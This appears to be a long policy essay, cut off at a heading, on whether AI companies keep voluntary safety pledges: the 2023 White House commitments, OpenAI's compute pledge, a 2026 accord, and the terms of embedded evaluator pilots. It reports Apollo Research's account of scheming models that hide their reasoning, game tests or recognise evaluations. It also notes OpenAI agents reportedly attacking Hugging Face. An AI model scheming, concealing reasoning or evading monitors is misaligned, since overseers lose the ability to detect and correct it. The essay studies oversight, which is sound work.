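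Like SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, these scores are based on documents rather than conduct, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets zero. Wang and colleagues note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Companies also have more reason to stay silent about security than about any other area, since details may help a thief.

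The ranking is unfair to some companies as well. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Several companies that scored zero on weight security build few models of their own, even though the White House had asked all the companies for the same commitments. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, and large developers publish more about their models anyway. The team could not tell whether the pledges had changed what any company did.

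The study shows convincingly that for about half of the promises, nobody outside the companies could tell whether the companies had kept them. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. The July version also covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, so a signatory could have released a series of models just below GPT-4 without having promised anything about them. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

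Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a commitment has been met, set different commitments for different kinds of company, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. On that schedule, a report from the first seven companies would have been due in January 2024, and it would have taken them very little effort.

### Seoul and the Paris deadline

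The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check because they had a deadline. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025, and anyone could check online whether a company had done so.

Many signatories published their frameworks by the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in the last week or so before the summit, which suggests that the date mattered to them. By that spring, twelve of the twenty signatories had published at least a draft. Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China were among those that had not. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a document marked as a draft and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the finished framework in August 2025.

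A success rate of 60% is respectable for a promise with no penalty, but the companies could keep this one by writing a document. They had also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. That promise is much harder to keep, and outsiders have no comparable way to tell whether a company has kept it. SaferAI's scores for the twelve frameworks showed that most companies then wrote limits too vague for anyone to tell when they had broken one.

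### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work.

The pledge was unusually concrete because it named a resource, a share and a period. Unlike most safety promises, it would have required the company to give something up every day. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised 20%. According to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing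 it.

If the reports are right, OpenAI failed to deliver the share it promised, but the people who spoke to Fortune disagreed about what the promise meant. OpenAI might have owed the team a fifth of its July 2023 capacity throughout the four years, or a smaller amount each year that added up to a fifth, or very little until the final year. Even on the most generous reading, the words "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of 2023 capacity, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI grew. If total capacity tripled every year, for example, that share would fall to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

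In August 2024 Altman restated the promise, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original promise was for research on controlling superintelligence. The new category could include almost anything a company does to make its products safer, such as filtering harmful requests, so OpenAI could meet much of the commitment with work it would have done anyway.

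OpenAI published nothing that could show whether it had kept either version of the pledge. The 2023 White House study doesn't help, because its rubric covers only whether a company advances safety research, not how much computing power that research gets. OpenAI ranked first in the study, which covered documents published up to the end of 2024, even though it had dissolved the team earlier that year.

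OpenAI could have made the promise credible at the start by giving up control over the computers. For example, it could have signed a contract reserving the machines for the team unless the team's leaders released them, and published the team's usage every quarter. The promise was supposed to matter when the company ran short of computing power for its products, and both steps would have been awkward for it then.

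### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, six company leaders signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Musk for xAI. Later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

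According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the text is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures. It contains four commitments, which originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. The table lists each commitment, its new deadline, and the least a company could do and still claim to have met it.

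| Commitment | Deadline | The least that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 | Standards that the company sets as low as it likes |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed | Form it by December 31, 2026 | A very small team |
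| An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | An auditor that has not started work |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to have it meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance | An attempt to arrange a meeting |

The word "aim" in the White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), makes the board review a target rather than a promise. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

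Even so, the dates are an improvement. After Seoul, companies that had delayed for months published their frameworks when a deadline arrived. The new deadlines also follow Schelling's advice to break a large promise into small ones, so that neither side has to trust the other with much at once. By early January, anyone will be able to ask six companies to name their auditors, and a company that can't will have broken a specific promise within five weeks of making it.

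The voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and top AI leaders has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". His reasons were that the companies themselves are at stake if something goes wrong and that they are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

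The argument from reputation works best for disasters that everyone can see. Concern for reputation gives a company much less reason to fix a weak control that has not yet failed. The argument from reciprocity is weakened because none of the four commitments gives a signatory the right to inspect another. Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, and the company need not publish their findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but by Altman's account they had not yet written them.

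The government is better placed to act as a forum than it was in 2023. Trump announced in October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which adopted its charter later that month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). About nine weeks after the signatories signed the accord, the task force called them in and got them to give dates. It can ask questions and complain in public, but so far nobody has the job of penalizing a company that breaks the accord.

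The threat of a law can partly substitute for a penalty, because a company that expects Congress to act if pledges fail has a reason to keep them. When the companies made their commitments in 2023, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the administration was moving "urgently on regulatory action". That threat was weaker in September 2026. The accord said only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). Members of Congress have since proposed several bills, and the accord may work better if one of them starts to look likely to pass.

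In August 2026 the leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review their most advanced models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers. Only officials could hold a company to it, and nobody else could tell whether they had tried. In December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026), the principles describe "a human-centred approach" to AI. That promise is so broad that a company would struggle to break it or to prove that it had kept it.

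### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In September 2026, before the White House meeting, Amodei publicly asked frontier developers to move at a common, slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. But none of the accord's four commitments limits how fast anyone develops AI. After signing it, Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

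A simple game shows why it is harder for developers to agree on a pace than on auditors. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep to a common pace or race ahead. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for each company, and only their order matters for now.

| | B keeps the pace | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pace** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

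A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the pace and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept the pace. If they play only once, a pledge changes nothing, because each company still gains by breaking it.

Real companies choose again every month, so reciprocity can help. Suppose A races secretly and earns 4 points a month instead of the 3 it would earn by keeping the pace. Once B notices and races too, A earns 2 points a month instead of 3 for as long as the contest lasts. If the chance that the contest continues is the same every month, A's expected gains and losses balance when there is a 50% chance that the contest is still undecided when B notices. If that chance is higher, A does better by keeping its word.

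The result depends heavily on how quickly B can notice cheating. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody wins outright, the contest has a 53% chance of lasting six months (0.9⁶) but only a 28% chance of lasting twelve. Companies could sustain a common pace if they could spot cheating within six months, but not if they needed a year. The closer developers think they are to AI that improves itself, the sooner they expect the contest to end, and the faster they need to detect cheating.

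This assumes that a company would most like to race alone, but executives who sincerely fear losing control of superintelligence might not. Suppose winning alone is worth only 2.5 to each company, because it comes with a serious chance of disaster, and the other numbers stay the same. Now A prefers to keep the pace if B does, and races only if it fears that B will. A pledge can then work without any penalty, by reassuring each company that the other will keep the pace. With these numbers, A should keep the pace if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will.

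Two-thirds is a hard standard to meet in a larger group. The accord has six signatories, so each depends on five others. If one company racing is enough to spoil the arrangement, and each of the five is independently 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all of them do is 59%, which is below two-thirds. This calculation leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every developer in China.

It is hard to tell which game the companies are playing. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay are some evidence for the second, because in the first game nobody slows down alone. But those stops lasted only weeks, and a company might accept that for its reputation while refusing to stop for a year. A leading developer could also favour a common pace for selfish reasons, since it would benefit whoever is ahead when it starts. Public calls to slow down don't show which game it is, because a company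 that planned to cheat would make them too.

The table also covers only the two developers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants to change "the race dynamics" because the American public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. If he is right, even a pace that suits both companies may be too fast for other people.

Developers would need to agree on a few things that others can measure for a pledge about the pace of AI development to last, such as the computing power used in their largest training runs and the date staff first get access to each new model. They would also need to learn each other's figures within weeks. No company will take a rival's word for these figures, and few would let a rival's staff in to check them.

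## Outside evaluators: access, independence and publication

Developers that refuse to show their records to a rival may still show them to a third party that competes with none of them. People often use several terms for these outsiders interchangeably, but the terms cover quite different kinds of work.

Testing a finished model means giving it questions and tasks shortly before its release and reporting what it can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mostly concerns this kind of testing, and defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) adds that outsiders can bring independent methods and expertise that a developer lacks.

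An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal models, records or staff. They can examine a model still in training and see how the company reacts when something goes wrong. An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. An auditor may also work inside the company, but an embedded evaluator who only follows up whatever looks worrying is not auditing. If that evaluator spends six weeks at OpenAI and finds nothing alarming, readers still won't know whether OpenAI kept a particular promise.

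Outside evaluators mainly help by allowing someone other than the developer to see whether it kept its plan. They can also judge the developer's conduct if someone has given them a standard. They cannot punish a breach or stop the developer from rewriting the plan.

### Access, independence and the right to publish

An outside check needs three things, and a developer can grant each of them generously or in name only.

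Access covers what the evaluators may examine, how long they have, whom they may talk to, and what happens when they ask for more. Evaluators rarely know at the start which records will matter, so an agreement that lets the developer refuse every later request may be much less useful than it seems.

Independence depends partly on who pays. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any payment that depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from evaluations of it. Other groups take no money from developers, which removes one conflict of interest, but they still need developers to invite them back. By contrast, assessors under European product rules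 have no commercial stake in what they assess, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

Who chooses which risks to test matters just as much, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts that choice as part of an evaluator's independence. A developer could pay the evaluator nothing, grant full access and publish the full report, but still learn little if it asked only about dangers it had already dealt with.

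The right to publish covers what evaluators may tell the public and who can edit it. It should include a right to describe any restrictions on what they publish, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, readers cannot tell whether a report shows no problems because the evaluators found none or because the developer removed them.

Deeper access tends to make publication harder, because the report could reveal more of the developer's secrets. A developer has little reason to edit a report by an evaluator who has used only the public version of a model, but even a paragraph by one who has read the training code could give away months of the company's work.

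### Why testing the finished model was not enough

Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in the summer of 2026, and that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated the breach.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper also describes the dangers of internal use and of models that recognize when they are being tested. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every place where staff run the model.

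Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a more detailed argument about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A scheming model can escape detection only if two things are true of it:

1. It chooses well when to misbehave, and avoids doing so where its developers can see.
2. People cannot follow its reasoning well enough to work out what it would do in other situations.

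What is true of the finished model might not be true of an earlier version. Suppose a model halfway through training writes openly about gaming its tests. The developer notices and trains it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. The model writes about gaming less often, but some of this reasoning returns, so the developer repeats the training. Each step is reasonable, but after enough rounds the developer may have taught the model to stop writing such things down. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't know how its reasoning came to look clean.

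Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. If a model hid its aims at every stage, looking earlier would not help. But testing during training delays release less than testing a finished model, because evaluators can work while the training run continues, whereas later tests hold up the release for as long as they last.

The main cost is the risk to the developer's secrets, and Apollo proposes building up access in stages:

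| Stage | What the evaluator examines | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | Versions of the model saved during training | A bad tendency that later training hides |
| Data inspections | Training examples, tasks and reward signals, and the model's attempts at the tasks | Whether training rewarded the bad tendency |
| Process reviews | A log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded | Whether the developer fixed a problem or only its symptoms |

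Some secrets, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk. A developer can protect these by having evaluators work on its own machines and limiting how much they can copy out. Other secrets fit into a sentence or two, which an evaluator can simply remember, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo points out that financial auditors and chip factories already handle secrets of this kind for competing clients. This is encouraging, though they had decades to earn that trust.

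Apollo's impression is that developers' alignment teams are already rushed, and developers have little commercial reason to search for hidden problems that don't hurt the product. They know their own systems far better than any outsider and could hire more staff to do all this themselves, but they could not prove to anyone that they had searched thoroughly without sharing the evidence.

### OpenAI's promise and OpenAI's terms

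In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees, and on September 12 Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. They would have desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms. By then it said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work.

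On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares an ordinary reading of Altman's promise with the terms described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some of Apollo's terms come from its thread on X.

| | What "employee-like" suggests | Apollo Research | Transluce |
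|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal systems in general | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Open-ended | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Contact with staff | Any colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | No right to interview staff in the published terms |
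| Internal messages | The company's chat system | No access | No access |
| Redaction | Evaluators publish what they find | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Attestation | None | Apollo may publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | None in the published terms |
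| Publication | A right to publish | Two public reports, with their limitations | One public report, covering released models only |

Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Its pilot does not appear to fulfil Altman's promise, although OpenAI may still fulfil it later. The two organizations plan a more complete assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027.

The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alarm in October. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo finds the evidence itself, perhaps in records that OpenAI must let it see. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

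Transluce's publication rule could hide more, because Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and is not allowed to publish any results about it. If OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in the internal one, the public report would describe only the tests' success on released models. Transluce could state in the report that the restrictions had affected its conclusions, and the complete version would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

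Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs a check like this before it gives outsiders access to its models. But unless it had to give its reasons, it could also use the check to turn away a researcher who had criticized it.

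The METR and Goodfire pilots differ from these and from each other. OpenAI says, in an announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that METR will look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, which makes this the most independent of the four pilots in its choice of questions. Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. It is unusual for a client to try to buy its auditor, but Goodfire's refusal is a fairly good sign of independence.

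Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might learn about a problem nobody had thought to mention.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Evaluators can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. It makes sense to start with a pilot, and no law required OpenAI to run one. But there were no standards in September either, when Altman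 made his promise.

Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome the pilots but also say plainly that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which requires signatories to hire an outside auditor by December 31, and did not mention the pledge. If OpenAI measures itself against the accord, the looser of the two promises, it can keep that one and let the pledge lapse without announcing a change.

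By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed even about the narrower terms. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the "initial access" OpenAI had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

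Both men could be right, since Chen used the word "initial". OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one training run and add more later, while Apollo expected the four areas it had announced. Either way, OpenAI decides how much Apollo sees, and Apollo can do little except complain or leave. By complaining, Apollo at least made the problem public within three weeks of the announcement. An evaluator without the right to describe its own conditions might have had to finish the job and publish a thin report without explaining why.

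### METR at Anthropic

METR has already completed an assessment of this kind at another developer. METR (2025) set out to assess the risk from each AI company as a whole instead of one model at a time. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

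The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. METR compared growth in the index since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent growth, as a multiple of earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
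| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

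These figures are uncertain, since 1.1 would mean that hardly anything has changed and 2.9 would mean that Anthropic is making almost three years of progress in one. The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to the tests less than others do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, a conclusion it could not have reached without internal data.

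Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to anyone trying to do the same. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

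The same work exposed a problem in one of Anthropic's publications. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

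The public sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling, and a reader of that sentence would have thought the company was safely below it. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. This is the best example so far of what embedded evaluators can do that readers of published documents can't.

This was also not METR's first unfavourable finding about Anthropic. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it thought that a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to be much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic kept working with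 METR afterwards, which is encouraging, because it could easily have looked for a gentler evaluator.

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators employee-level access. A few days after Altman's pledge, it named the consulting firm Accenture as its embedded evaluator and said it would pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years, Constantin reports. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. Accenture also uses Anthropic's coding tool more widely than any other customer. With about $200 million a year at stake and a business built partly on the tool, Accenture has strong reasons not to upset Anthropic. METR's assessment was much more independent, but it began a month before the September pledge and did not include employee-level access.

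### Testing a developer's claims one at a time

Apollo suggests a more disciplined way of using whatever access evaluators get. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify particular safety claims that a developer makes. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

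1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while staff were using the model internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

Because the developer has to state the claim first, it cannot decide afterwards what the evaluation was about. Each claim also determines what access the evaluator needs. Checking the first requires seeing the training data and rewards, and checking the third requires records of how staff used the model. OpenAI adopted versions of all four claims for Apollo's pilot. If Apollo can examine only one part of one model's training, it might test some of the first claim for that model but could say almost nothing about the third. Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient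 to assess the claims.

Some of these claims are much easier to disprove than to prove. One clear case of attempted sabotage would falsify the third, but no sample can establish that sabotage was never attempted. Suppose staff ran a model 10 million times, and an evaluator reads 30,000 of those runs at random and finds nothing. If the evaluator recognizes every attempt it reads, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, which still allows up to 1,000 attempts. An automated search of all the runs would help, but the result would depend on how well the search works. A developer would do better to claim that attempts were rarer than some stated rate, because an evaluator could check that.

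Evaluators who examine only the developer's claims may also miss dangers those claims don't cover. METR's arrangement with OpenAI, in which METR sets its own priorities, is better suited to finding them. There is a good case for doing both, with time reserved for each so that checking claims doesn't take all of it.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe this in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. The levels range from audits of a company's systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

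METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and Transluce's six at OpenAI both look closer to the bottom of this scale than the top. Both arrangements are temporary, and the developer controls much of what the evaluator sees. An evaluator in that position can catch mistakes, exaggeration and wishful thinking, but would have trouble detecting what a company deliberately hid.

Publishing each audit's level would be useful once audits become common, which may happen after Illinois starts requiring them in 2028. Otherwise, companies could call themselves "audited" whether the auditor spent a week reading policies or a year reading logs. A company might aim for the label, though, and a low-level audit on a narrow question might reassure people more than it should, so the level should appear next to the claims the auditor tested. Transluce plans something similar for its OpenAI report, where it will document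 its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### A bad finding with the evidence removed

Suppose an evaluator publishes a single finding, that the developer's monitoring failed to catch serious misbehaviour during training. The developer did not block the finding but removed all the evidence for it as confidential. How much should a reader believe the finding?

Quite a lot, if the evaluator has a good record. Suppose the reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the monitoring is bad. A frank evaluator would report a failure 80% of the time if the monitoring is bad, and 10% of the time, by mistake, if it is good. After the report, the chance that the monitoring is bad is

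0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%.

Now suppose the evaluator is timid because it wants the developer to invite it back. It reports a failure only 40% of the time when the monitoring is bad, and 2% of the time when it is good. If this evaluator reports a failure, the chance that the monitoring is bad rises to about 90%. Evaluators who depend on a developer are therefore more believable when they criticize it.

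Good news, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the frank evaluator. If that evaluator reports no failure, the chance of bad monitoring falls from 30% to about 9%, but it falls only to about 21% if the timid one reports none. A favourable report should hardly change anyone's mind if its evidence has been removed and the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill.

The reader should not infer much from the redaction itself, since a developer would remove the evidence whether it wanted to hide a problem or protect its methods from theft. The reader also cannot tell how serious the misbehaviour was, how often it happened, or whether the developer has since repaired the monitoring. The evaluator may also have misread what it saw. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were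 very unsure how to combine it. A reader of that assessment can reasonably believe that progress at Anthropic has sped up, probably by a lot, but has much less reason to rely on the estimate that its pace has doubled. That estimate is nevertheless what reached the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

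Evaluators could make such findings more useful without revealing secrets by stating how confident they would be from the published evidence alone and how confident they are with everything they saw. If the two figures were 60% and 90%, readers would know how much they were taking on trust. Developers could also agree to release the removed evidence after a year or two, when rivals would gain less from it.

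A second evaluator that the developer did not choose could read the full report and say publicly whether it agreed, but none of the published terms provides for one. In Transluce's case, the Safety and Security Committee is guaranteed to see the complete findings, and it may be able to act on what the public cannot see. But the committee is part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it is hardly an outsider.

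## Boards, trusts and state attorneys general

Transluce's full findings about OpenAI will go to a board committee. Unlike an evaluator, directors can refuse to approve a model's release, delay it until someone fixes a problem, or dismiss the chief executive. A board can therefore judge whether executives have kept to a plan, impose consequences if they haven't, and sometimes control how the plan changes. Whether it has to do any of this depends on whom the directors serve and who can sue them.

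### Whom directors serve

Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. They must inform themselves properly before they decide, and they must put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, that means the interests of the company and its shareholders. The board may delay a dangerous model because a disaster would be bad for business, but it has no separate duty to a stated mission.

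A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both PBCs. But Delaware law lets a PBC's board choose profit over the public benefit, as *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025) points out.

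The directors of a nonprofit must serve its mission, and the state can sue them if they don't. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

| | Ordinary company | PBC | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
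| May directors put profit ahead of the mission? | Yes | Yes, after weighing both | No |
| Who can enforce the mission? | Nobody, unless another law or contract applies | Shareholders, who often gain when profit wins | The state attorney general, and sometimes a donor |

### Altman's dismissal and return

Until 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole business. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who removed him left the board. The episode started the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

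The board had the legal power it needed but could not use it when nearly the entire staff opposed it. It had also published very little evidence, so employees could not judge whether it was right. Because the board did not accuse the executive of breaking a specific safety promise, the episode is a weaker guide to what would happen if a board dismissed an executive for that reason and could prove it.

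OpenAI's directors have had more success with the less drastic step of delaying a model. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates, quotes his testimony in a review of OpenAI's new structure.

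### What OpenAI agreed with two states

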